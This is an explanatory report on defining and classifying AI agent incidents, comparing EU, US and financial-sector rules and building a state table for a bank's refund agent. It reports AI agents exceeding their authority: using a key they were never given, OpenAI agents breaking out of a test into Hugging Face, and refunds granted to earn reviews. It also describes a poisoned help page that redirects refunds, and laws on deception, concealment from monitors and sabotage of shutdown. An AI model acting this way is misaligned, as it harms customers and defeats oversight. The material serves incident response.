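These ratings greatly affect severity, but they are not severity levels, since an unmanaged system may be working perfectly. By the bank's earlier figures, an attacker who directs the agent's refunds costs the bank about $167,000 an hour. The further loss from the same attack is about $5,600 if staff can revoke the key themselves in two minutes, but $500,000 if they have to wait three hours for the supplier.

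The bank does better to score incidents by the harm that could still occur before containment, and to keep a separate figure for harm already done, which its lawyers will need. A scale based only on losses so far would rank a $5,000 double payment that has already stopped above a stolen key that nobody has used.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

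- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" extends the definition to advice. The article *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI. Sam restart systemu nie wystarczy*, in the Polish business newspaper Gazeta Prawna, explains that an AI system's output can lead to a serious incident when a person relies on it to make a harmful decision. The fundamental-rights outcome matters most to a lender. If a credit-scoring model slowly became worse at judging applicants of one ethnic origin, its owner could have a serious incident even if nobody was injured and the service never went down.

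Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, or ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or disrupted infrastructure. Gazeta Prawna notes that a provider may send an incomplete report first and add to it later. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect later analysis of the causes. A quick rollback to stop the harm is containment rather than investigation, but an engineer who doesn't copy the faulty version first might have to explain that distinction to a regulator.

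In September 2025 the Commission published draft guidance on these duties. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2025), the draft also covers how Article 73 interacts with reporting duties under other EU laws. This matters to banks because a provider of certain high-risk systems that already has equivalent duties under those laws needs to report only fundamental-rights breaches under the AI Act.

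Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft assumes an incident involves one system and one occurrence. They cite fuel-pricing algorithms in Germany that reacted to one another and pushed up prices without explicit agreement. At the bank, a customer might be refunded twice because the billing system and the agent each followed their rules. If the form had space for only one system, the bank would probably name the wrong one, or report nothing because neither malfunctioned.

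**The high-risk duties do not apply yet.** The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), the consultation notice for the draft guidance, gave August 2026 as the start date, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the main high-risk rules. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as credit assessment and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Article 73, which contains the reporting duty, is in a different chapter from the postponed rules. However, those rules include the ones that determine which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty probably covers no systems until they apply. A system in use before the relevant date will fall under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.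 The refund agent may never be covered, because answering questions about fees is not one of the listed uses.

National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) stresses that developers of general-purpose models have had no such reprieve. Since August 2025, those whose models pose "systemic risk" have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice adds time limits, giving signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Such breaches include the theft of model weights and a model copying itself to an outside system.

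Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act made the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident reportable, but that future incidents may not be. The Act's definition would not cover an agent that escaped from its test environment but that staff caught before it did any damage, because none of the four outcomes would have occurred. The reporting duty still has some practical effect. The Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

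### California, New York and the OECD

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which are models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under SB 53, a "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
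- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. OpenAI's agents physically injured nobody in July 2026, so if their actions count, it is most likely under the deception clause, though that is open to dispute. The test was designed to measure hacking ability, not to elicit deception, but anyone arguing that the clause applies would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that catastrophic risk materially increased.

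Under the clause on stolen weights, the definition does not cover a theft until somebody is hurt. This would frustrate a responder, because a warning does the most good right after the theft, while investigators might still find the copy. By the time somebody is hurt, the thief may have passed on copies that nobody can retrieve.

New York's legislature originally chose an earlier trigger for reporting. The RAISE Act, as passed in 2025, covered events such as the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of controls, or a model acting autonomously without a user's request. Such events counted if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no such harm had happened. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's definitions closely but allows 72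 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) cannot penalise anyone for failing to report, but its definitions are useful because they also name situations that could lead to harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems directly or indirectly leads to harm. The kinds of harm resemble the EU's four outcomes but need not be serious. An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The paper also defines serious versions of both terms, and it defines an "AI disaster" as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope. The incident definition would also cover the double refund that the EU's draft guidance handles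 poorly, because it includes "a series of events" and "one or more" systems.

### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the government order an AI company to shut down a model. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill in July 2026. On 6 August, Lieu was still urging Congress to pass it, in an interview described in his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

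The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from providing them. The bank would probably be outside it and the bank's supplier inside. A "covered incident" would be any of four events:

1. Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one.
2. Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
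3. Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
4. A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill sets a harm threshold only for unintended conduct. It gives examples of loss of control, such as an AI system that changes its safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without permission, but the general wording sets no minimum harm. An agent that gives angry customers $40 refunds to keep its complaint count down is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, and a literal reader could call that a loss of control. The trigger is therefore far broader than the definitions of loss of control that require a potential catastrophe. The main protection against absurd results is that any government order must be proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy.

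The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, would have to determine that a covered incident had occurred before issuing an order. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to comply in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The company would also have to preserve the weights and records. It would have to tell users about the order as far as practicable, so the bank might learn from a notice that its agent was about to stop.

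The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says the bill would establish a graduated framework, from an initial slowdown to full shutdown. However, the bill's text only requires the Secretary to consider making companies build one. The framework would apply when there was evidence of a credible risk of an incident, which is close to how responders work. It would include switching dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

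All four of the bill's triggers for emergency powers exclude events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware concludes that a repeat of the Hugging Face intrusion would apparently not activate those powers, although the sponsors cited that intrusion as a reason for the bill. Arguably the exclusion would not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so the government could not rely on that argument succeeding in an emergency.

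A government order can also make a model unavailable without relying on any definition of an incident. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. A bank that relied on either model would have needed its fallback for more than two weeks, even though nothing was wrong with the model on either axis.

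### Older rules for exchanges and banks

Some financial regulations written before language models were common directly describe the condition of a failing or compromised computer system. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted one of them, Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI), in 2014. It covers US stock exchanges, clearing agencies and certain other firms whose computers the markets depend on, and it distinguishes three kinds of event.

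| Event | What the regulation covers | What it would look like in the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Systems disruption | An event that disrupts or "significantly degrades" a system's normal operation | The agent misquotes fees after an update |
| Systems compliance issue | A system operates in a way that breaks securities law or the firm's own rules | The agent follows its prompt exactly, but the prompt contradicts the published fee schedule |
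| Systems intrusion | Any unauthorised entry into a covered system | A thief gets into the payment system and takes nothing |

An event can belong to more than one kind, so an exchange can classify an attack that slows trading as both an intrusion and a disruption. The regulation also covers a system that works as built but still does the wrong thing, which many engineering definitions of failure leave out. It has no separate category for an AI agent that exceeds its authority. But its definition of an intrusion does not require an outside attacker, so an exchange's own agent using a supervisor's key could arguably count as one.

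The firm must notify the SEC immediately once responsible staff have a reasonable basis to conclude that an event has occurred, and must follow up in writing within 24 hours. If an event has no more than a minimal effect, the firm instead keeps a record of it and sends the SEC a quarterly summary of any such disruptions and intrusions.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025. An accompanying regulation sets numeric thresholds for a "major" incident. The incident must affect critical services, and it must also meet at least two of these conditions:

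- It affects more than 10% of the clients who use the service, more than 100,000 clients, or more than 10% of the service's usual daily transactions. Some other measures of clients and transactions also count.
- It lasts more than 24 hours, or causes more than two hours of downtime in a service that supports a critical or important function.
- It affects at least two EU countries.
- It costs, or is likely to cost, more than €100,000.
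- It damages the firm's reputation, for example through press coverage or repeated complaints.
- It affects data in a way that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements.

Successful, malicious and unauthorised access that may lead to data loss is enough by itself to make an incident major, and it also counts as affecting critical services. If an intruder entered an EU bank's server and copied its payment key, the bank would probably have to report a major incident even before the intruder used the key. EU law therefore treats the theft of a payment key as more urgent than California law treats the theft of a frontier model's weights.

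The thresholds work less well for silent degradation. Suppose an EU bank's agent gives 75 extra wrong answers a day for 30 days, at a cost of $40 each. The incident has lasted more than 24 hours, but it affects only about 2% of conversations and costs $90,000, so it meets one condition and is not major. If some affected customers live in a second EU country, it probably meets two, and the bank would have to report it even though customers are no worse off. A decline in a model's accuracy also may not qualify at all, because DORA's basic definition requires an event that compromises the security of the firm's systems.

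### Which rules apply now

| Rule | First report due | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days after awareness | Probably no effect before December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | In force |
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
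| AI Kill Switch Act | 15 days after awareness | Proposed |
| Regulation SCI | Immediately | In force |
| DORA | 4 hours after classification as major, and within 24 hours of awareness | In force |
| CIRCIA, the US law on cyber incidents in critical infrastructure | 72 hours after reasonable belief | Awaiting a final rule |

MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the rule implementing CIRCIA was still under White House review on 11 November, more than four years after Congress passed the law. A separate Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA.

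### Three cases under each definition

The differences are easiest to see when every definition is applied to the same three cases. In the first, for a month, the refund agent gives 100 wrong answers a day instead of 25, and nobody has attacked it. In the second, a thief has copied the weights of the frontier model behind the agent but has not used them. In the third, the agent finds a manager's company card and, without instruction, uses it to buy a $300 software subscription that would help it process refunds.

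| Definition | Silent quality loss | Stolen weights, no harm yet | Unauthorised purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responder's state | Degraded, trusted | Correct, compromised | Correct, suspected, after a control incident |
| NIST's proposed split | Malfunction, if the losses count as harm | AI cybersecurity incident | Malfunction, if $300 counts as harm |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Performance failure | Model theft | Rogue agentic AI |
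| OECD | Incident if customers lose money | Probably a hazard | Incident if the loss counts as harm to property |
| EU AI Act | No | None of the four outcomes, but the code of practice gives the developer five days to report | No |
| SB 53 | No | No, until someone is injured or killed | Almost certainly not |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No, below $100 million in damage | No, because a human took them | Arguably a loss of control |
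| Regulation SCI, at an exchange | Disruption, if significant | Intrusion, if the exchange's covered systems held the weights | Perhaps a compliance issue |
| DORA, at an EU bank | Major only if it meets two conditions | Probably major, if the bank's systems held the weights | No |

None of the incidents in the table is classified the same way under every rule. The rules differ most on the stolen weights, since security definitions count the theft immediately, while California's counts it only if it leads to an injury. The purchase shows the opposite problem, because the only AI-specific law in the table that might cover it is a bill that could lead to a shutdown order over $300. The laws written for AI barely cover the quality loss, although it would affect thousands of customers.

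### Why laws wait for harm

Most of the AI laws covered here classify incidents by their outcomes, but responders need to act before those outcomes occur. There are good reasons for this difference.

Harm is a practical basis for a legal definition because a court or regulator can verify a death or a financial loss independently, whereas whether the agent was "suspected" on Tuesday morning depends on the bank's own thresholds and logs. Companies that face fines for not reporting should also be able to tell in advance what they must report, and "serious harm to health" is easier to apply consistently across thousands of companies than "abnormal behaviour". A definition based on harm also stays usable when the technology changes.

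Earlier triggers could also overwhelm the regulator. The detector that wrongly flags one clean session in 1,000 would give the bank about 1,800 false alarms a year and 16 true ones. If 1,000 banks had to report every alarm, their regulator would receive about 1.8 million false reports a year. Companies might respond by monitoring less so that they have fewer alarms to report. The reporting burden is also a political obstacle. Many comments on the CIRCIA rule called for lighter reporting and clearer definitions, according to MeriTalk, and CISA was still considering them when it missed its September target.

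Harm can come too late to be a useful warning. A rule based on harm would not have required OpenAI to report its agents' internet access in May 2026, when outside pressure might still have prevented the intrusion into Hugging Face. TechRadar's contributor counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four AI companies disclosed between July and October, and about half of them reached an outside party. A trigger that required harm to outsiders would have missed the other half, which may hold the most useful lessons because the limits failed with little harm.

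Short deadlines do not ensure prompt reporting, because they usually start when a company becomes aware of the incident. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police that went undetected for 72 days, according to TechRadar, so a 15-day limit would have started on day 73. Companies can also be slow to report incidents they know about. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents breached a government system.

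Regulators can avoid much of the conflict by using separate thresholds for sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation by an industry body, distinguishes continuous information sharing, which helps everyone learn, from formal reports to a government about qualifying incidents and from the response itself. The bank can restrict its agent on a 0.9% chance of compromise without filing a report. Near-misses can go into a periodic summary, as minor disruptions and intrusions do under Regulation SCI, and a formal report can wait until the evidence or the harm is substantial. Theft of frontier weights should be an exception and be reported to the government immediately, because it is irreversible and too rare for the reports to overwhelm anyone.

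*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that AI providers define in advance which events count as incidents, notify a government agency promptly when one occurs, and then strengthen their defences. Definitions that fit each system would catch more incidents than a general list of harms. However, providers have an incentive to define incidents narrowly, so the agency would need the power to reject their definitions.

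For now, the bank has to use its own states alongside the legal categories. Whenever the commander declares the agent suspected, compromised or failed, the duty lawyer should start checking which legal categories apply and record the exact time of the declaration, because a regulator may later treat it as the moment the bank became aware. Under DORA, the bank could have as little as four hours to submit its initial notification after classifying the incident as major.

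## A full set of state definitions for one AI agent

A commander can declare a state quickly only if the bank has already written down what each state means. The table below defines the states for the refund agent, and all its figures are illustrative. In this example, the agent decides 1,000 refund requests needing judgement in a twelve-hour day, or about 83 an hour. Staff grade 20 of those an hour, and 2% of decisions normally contain a serious error.

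| State | Entry condition | Evidence | Time window | Who declares | First action | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No other row applies | Ledger checks, graded refunds, key log | Each shift | Duty engineer | Carry on | Another row applies |
| Degraded | Serious errors exceed 4% | Graded refunds | Last 500 cases | Duty engineer | Roll back any recent change; a person approves refunds above $100 | Errors stay below 2.5% over 500 cases decided after the repair |
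| Failed | The running error score (CUSUM) reaches 6.91, unexplained refunds pass $5,000, or the agent commits one forbidden act | Graded refunds, ledger, conversation log | After each case for the score; one hour for the losses | Duty commander | Send all requests to staff and the rules engine | Engineers have changed something, and a fresh test clears the agent |
| Suspected compromise | Refunds exceed twice the usual number and one of 20 has no matching charge, or someone uses the agent's key from an unfamiliar address | Ledger, key log | 30 minutes for the count, then ten to declare | Duty commander | Copy the logs; the payment system refuses the agent's key | Staff explain every odd refund and every use of the key, or the commander confirms a compromise |
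| Confirmed compromise | An attacker has accessed, altered or directed a named part | Planted text, edit history, logins | Ten minutes from the finding | Duty commander | Isolate that part and revoke every key it could reach | Staff have rebuilt from verified copies, closed the route and tested the safeguards, and an executive has accepted the remaining risk |
| Control incident | The agent breaks a limit in a significant way, and a search finds no instruction from the bank or an attacker | Payment system's log, conversation, memory, pages the agent read | Four hours for the search | Duty commander | Suspend every key the agent can use; pause agents that share its memory | Staff have closed the access, and a copy of the agent keeps to its limits in 30 replays |
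| Unknown | More than a tenth of the expected ledger checks are missing | Checks received, compared with refunds issued | 30 minutes | Duty engineer | A person checks each refund against the ledger | The monitor flags a planted wrong refund, and staff have reviewed the unchecked ones |

A bank with different fees and customers would need different limits. Nuclear plants' emergency thresholds are likewise specific to each site, according to NRC's *Emergency Action Level Development*.

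The time windows are the longest that staff may wait. In draft guidance, NEI, the US nuclear industry's trade body, tells plants not to wait for a time limit to run out if the condition will clearly last longer. Likewise, if refunds reach five times the usual number within ten minutes, the commander should order the ledger check without waiting the remaining twenty minutes. NEI also requires staff to verify a reading before they classify an emergency, for example against a second instrument. Here, staff use the ledger to verify the reading.

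Software could apply some of the rows automatically. *AIR* (2026) describes a framework in which an agent's operator writes rules with a trigger, a check, and actions to contain the incident and recover from it. Those parts match most of the table's columns, but a program makes the declaration. Automatic declaration would suit "unknown", which depends on a count, better than "confirmed compromise", which depends on someone's judgment of the evidence.

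### When two states hold at once

Nuclear plants have a simple rule for overlapping emergencies. Staff declare the highest class that any reading has reached, and two events in the same class do not add up to a higher one. The rule works because the four classes form a single scale of danger. The bank's states describe both the quality of the service and the bank's control of it, so it needs a different rule:

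> Every state that applies stays in force until its own exit condition is met. The state on the trust axis governs the response, so staff copy the evidence before they change anything. For each of the agent's functions, the tightest restriction applies.

If the agent is both degraded and suspected of being compromised, the rules for suspected compromise apply. Refunds stop instead of going to a person for approval, and engineers roll nothing back until the model, memory and logs have been copied. If the commander later lifts the suspicion, the agent is still degraded. Because the rule applies to each function separately, customers may still be able to block stolen cards through the agent while refunds are off.

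If several trust states apply to the same part, confirmed compromise takes precedence over a control incident, and a control incident takes precedence over a suspicion. "Unknown" never replaces a state that staff have already declared, because losing a monitor is no reason to drop an earlier suspicion.

The bank should not adopt the nuclear rule against adding events together, because two independent signs of an attacker make an attack much more likely than one does. Given the earlier cost figures, two signs can justify stopping the agent instead of just blocking its refunds.

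### The supplier changes the model

On Sunday night the supplier replaces the model without notice, and the rate of serious errors in refunds rises from 2% to 4%. At 1,000 decisions a day, that is 20 more serious errors. The percentages below are expected averages, so real counts would vary.

| Time | What staff see | State under the table |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Two runs of the daily test prompts give unfamiliar answers | Open: normal or unknown |
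| Monday 20:00 | Errors are at 3.0% of the last 500 cases, because about half the cases predate the change | Clear: normal |
| Tuesday 20:00 | Errors are at 3.9% | Clear: normal |
| Wednesday 09:00 | The window holds only new cases, and errors are at about 4% | Open: normal or degraded |
| Wednesday 20:00 | The running error score is close to 6.91 | Open: degraded or failed |

On Monday morning, one engineer could reasonably call the agent normal because no reading has crossed a limit, while another could call its quality unknown because all the existing grades are for a model the bank no longer uses. By Wednesday they could disagree about the threshold. The condition requires the error rate to *exceed* 4%, and an agent with a true rate of 4% exceeds that in only about 44% of 500-case windows.

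The bank can settle both arguments by starting a new count whenever a second test confirms a change of model. Staff set the old grades aside, grade every judgement case instead of 20 an hour, and use Wald's test to decide whether the error rate is 2% or 4%. If errors have doubled, the test needs about 530 cases on average to reach a decision, which takes a little over six hours, so the engineer could declare the agent degraded on Monday afternoon. If the test has reached no decision by closing time, the agent counts as degraded. The extra grading requires four times the usual staff, but only for a day.

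Wednesday evening's problem is harder to fix. The bank tuned the running score to detect a rate of 5%, but the score also climbs slowly at 4% and reaches the limit for "failed" after about three days on average. No quick test can separate 4% from 5%. The bank could instead count a degraded agent as failed if nobody has repaired it within three days, and not let a slow rise in the score change its state before then.

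The first action also needs amending. Engineers cannot roll back a model that only the supplier controls, so the row should list a second model that the bank has already tested.

### A poisoned help page

Late on Tuesday, an attacker edits the help page about closed accounts to instruct the agent to send refunds on those accounts to whatever account the caller names. Strangers start claiming refunds of old fees that the bank charged to other people.

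| Time | What staff see | State under the table |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 09:00 | Refund requests are up 12%, satisfaction is high, and every refund matches a real charge | Clear, but wrong: normal |
| 12:00 | Graders have found ten serious errors in 80 cases, and the running score is 6.99 | Clear: failed |
| 12:30 | All ten payments went to accounts opened this month | Open: failed only, or also suspected compromise |
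| 14:00 | The page's edit came from the login of an employee who was on a flight | Clear: confirmed compromise of the page |

High satisfaction scores aren't reassuring here, because the people rating the agent are the ones receiving the money, and the former customers whose refunds went astray don't know about it. Pursuing high scores can also cause the problem. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe* cites a CNBC report about a customer-service AI that granted unauthorised refunds to get positive reviews. The bank should leave satisfaction out of the evidence column.

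The table does catch the errors by noon, and the agent goes straight from normal to failed because the 500-case window is still below 4%. But declaring failure leads to a poor first action, because requests move to human staff, who may consult the same help page and keep paying strangers. An engineer might also mistake the false rule for a colleague's error and correct the page without keeping a copy.

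At 12:30 neither entry condition for suspected compromise applies, because refunds have not doubled and they all have matching charges. The security analyst would point to the new accounts, while the engineer could answer that a badly written rule would also attract new customers. Two amendments would settle this. The ledger check, which compares amounts, should also compare the recipient with the account holder, which would catch the first payment to a stranger. The commander should also declare suspected compromise whenever three serious errors in a day share a source page or an unusual kind of recipient, whatever the total number of refunds. Under the overlap rule, staff would then copy the page before correcting it and block both the agent and human staff from using it.

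### A key the agent was not meant to have

An engineer testing a connection leaves the complaints team's payment key in the agent's configuration. On Thursday the refund tool times out, and the agent uses that key to pay a customer the $40 she is owed. No attacker is involved, but nobody at the bank knows this yet. *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also used credentials nobody had given them.

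| Time | What staff see | State under the table |
|---|---|---|
| 11:05 | The payment system reports the complaints team's key in use on the agent's machine | Open: no row fits |
| 11:15 | The ledger shows that the customer was owed the money | Clear on quality: normal |
| 11:30 | The payment system refuses the agent's own key, but the complaints key still works | Clear about the action, which fails |
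| 15:00 | Staff have searched the conversation, memory, pages and tool replies and found no instruction | Clear, if they accept the search: control incident |

At 11:05 no row in the table applies. The row for suspected compromise covers someone else using the agent's key, but here the agent has used someone else's key. The row for control incidents applies only after a search, which can take four hours. A cautious commander would declare a suspected compromise anyway, but one who followed the table literally would have no state to declare, and the agent would meanwhile keep a key it should not have.

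The engineer might also object that the agent broke no limit because the bank put the key there. But Eurasia Review separates permission to use a tool from authority for each use of it. The bank can make that distinction checkable by listing an owner and a purpose for every key. It should immediately classify any use outside the listed purpose as a suspected compromise, and can reclassify it as a control incident when the search ends.

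The action for suspected compromise also has to change. The payment system should refuse every request from the agent's machines, whichever key they use. Jessica Ji, a Georgetown University analyst whom Gold interviewed, similarly proposes that people be able to switch off a model's network access by hand during risky AI tests.

Two competent responders could still disagree about whether the search was good enough, so the bank should list the places to search and keep the agent under suspicion if staff haven't finished in four hours. Staff may want an AI model to read the logs, in which case the October 2026 US practices advise people to verify the key facts and cross-check with models from a different family, as National Law Review reports. The bank could also leave a decoy key where the agent has no reason to look. The US practices suggest such "canaries" for detecting agents that have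 gone out of bounds, according to The Vanguard USA.

### A holiday without monitoring

The ledger-check program crashes on New Year's Day, when the agent is handling only about ten refunds an hour and most of the bank's staff are at home.

| Time | What staff see | State under the table |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The dashboard shows no errors, because no checks are running | Clear, but wrong: normal |
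| 09:30 | None of the five expected checks has arrived | Clear: unknown |
| 09:40 | The duty engineer does not answer the phone | Open: nobody can declare |
| 10:30 | A deputy answers and finds the key log intact but no cause for the crash | Open: unknown only, or also suspected compromise |
| 13:00 | The checks return, and the monitor flags a planted wrong refund | Clear: still unknown, until staff review the unchecked refunds |

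By 10:30 the agent has issued about 15 unchecked refunds, so the row should let software declare the state and block refunds until someone arrives to check them.

The threshold also works poorly when there are few refunds to check. If the bank expects only five checks in half an hour, one late check is a fifth of the total and would trigger the state. If no customer asked for a refund all morning, the bank would expect no checks and would not notice that the monitor had stopped working. NEI warns plants about a similar problem, advising them not to use terms such as "off-scale low" in thresholds because staff may be unable to tell that reading from a broken instrument. The bank can send a known wrong refund through the monitor every 15 minutes, without paying it, and declare the state when the monitor misses two in a row.

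Suppose the engineer had scheduled maintenance on the monitor from nine to ten. NEI does not require a declaration when planned work causes an expected reading, provided the work goes as planned and the plant stays within its licence. The bank should be stricter, because an agent without a monitor can still pay out money. It could skip the declaration for planned work if refunds stay off throughout, and declare the agent's quality unknown if the work overruns.

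The deputy also asks whether someone broke the monitor on purpose. An attacker might well choose a holiday, when few staff are working, but the monitor could also have crashed on its own. With a one-hour deadline, the commander would declare a suspected compromise if nobody had found an innocent cause by then.

### Checking the table against published guidance

Saul advises organisations to write a record for one AI system before moving on to others. It should list the system's identities, its data flows and its failure modes, including how it degrades and what drift looks like. It should also contain a containment decision tree, which sets out what staff can isolate without breaking the service and what doing nothing would cost. The state table covers the failure modes fairly well. It gives one first action per state, though, and the right action also depends on which part has the problem.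 A short tree can fill that gap:

1. Can money still leave wrongly? If so, or if nobody knows, the payment system refuses all requests from the agent's machines. This costs about $2,000 a day, and the duty commander can order it alone.
2. Can account details still reach strangers? If so, staff block account lookups, and the agent answers only general questions.
3. Can staff separate the affected part? If so, they isolate it. If not, they stop the agent at $40,000 a day, with the approval of an executive on call.
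4. Does the repair change the system? If so, staff copy the evidence first.

The tree includes costs and approvals because Saul wants each decision to have an owner who is authorized to accept its business cost. The state table lists who declares a state but not who may spend $40,000. For the third step, the Coalition for Secure AI suggests quarantining a data source, resetting a memory or disabling tools, depending on the system's design. The refund agent has all three components, so the tree needs a branch for each.

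*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) says every AI system needs a short-term containment plan before deployment, because finding the cause of a fault can take weeks. The bank's plan would work for only a few hours, which is a more serious weakness. When the agent stops issuing refunds, about 83 requests an hour go to staff who can handle 30. If the bank has promised refunds within four hours, at most 120 requests can wait, and the queue passes that number after about two and a quarter hours. The bank needs nearly three times as many trained reviewers on call, or a longer deadline for refunds.

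The table also omits log retention. Saul recommends keeping logs for at least the average time the organisation takes to detect an incident. That seems too short, since many incidents take longer than average to detect. TechRadar reports that Google needed roughly four months to confirm a breach involving its Gemini model. If the bank deleted its records of page edits after 30 days, it might never find out who had poisoned an old help page.

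### What a tabletop exercise would test

In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an invented incident without touching the real system. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends holding one every quarter, with a different type of scenario each time and people from several departments. Brennen describes a 60-minute version in which players decide what to do about a fictional AI system. The four timelines above would work as scripts.

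The most important test is whether two people who read the same evidence declare the same state. The organiser could put two commanders in separate rooms, give each the evidence in the order it would arrive, and record the state, the action and the time taken. If they choose different states but take the same action, the bank can fix the wording later. It is more urgent to fix a first action so vague that commanders who choose the same state do different things.

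A few sessions cannot prove that the definitions work. If two commanders disagree in one case out of five, all five pairs in a test would still agree about a third of the time. Disagreements are more informative than agreements because each one points to a cell in the table that needs work.

The organiser should judge players only on what they could have known at the time. NEI applies this rule to real declarations, even ones that a plant later withdraws. At least one scenario should contain no fault in the agent. For example, refunds double because the bank charged a fee by mistake overnight, and all 20 refunds in the check match a charge, so a commander who shuts the agent down has made an expensive error. Attacks should not dominate the scripts. In-Q-Tel's 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents, which Brennen cites, found no attacker in 95% of them. However, those incidents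 predate today's agents, and successful attacks may go unreported.

Talking through an incident cannot show whether the payment system refuses the agent's requests. The bank needs a technical drill to test that, which the Coalition for Secure AI lists separately. Players also won't notice a miscalculated threshold, because they take the numbers on the page as given. US regulators have sanctioned nuclear plants for this kind of mistake. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Emergency Preparedness* reports that an error at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland set the threshold for the most serious class of emergency too low. A second person should therefore recalculate each of the bank's limits from the original data.

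The bank should use exercises to delete conditions as well as add them. In its latest revision, NEI (2024) dropped a threshold based on radioactivity in water samples because collecting and analysing a sample could take hours, and the limit was 15 minutes. It removed others because the events were too minor to justify an emergency. The bank could apply the same tests to its own table. If commanders repeatedly fail to get a reading before the deadline, the bank should leave that reading for the later investigation and base the entry condition on evidence they can get in time.
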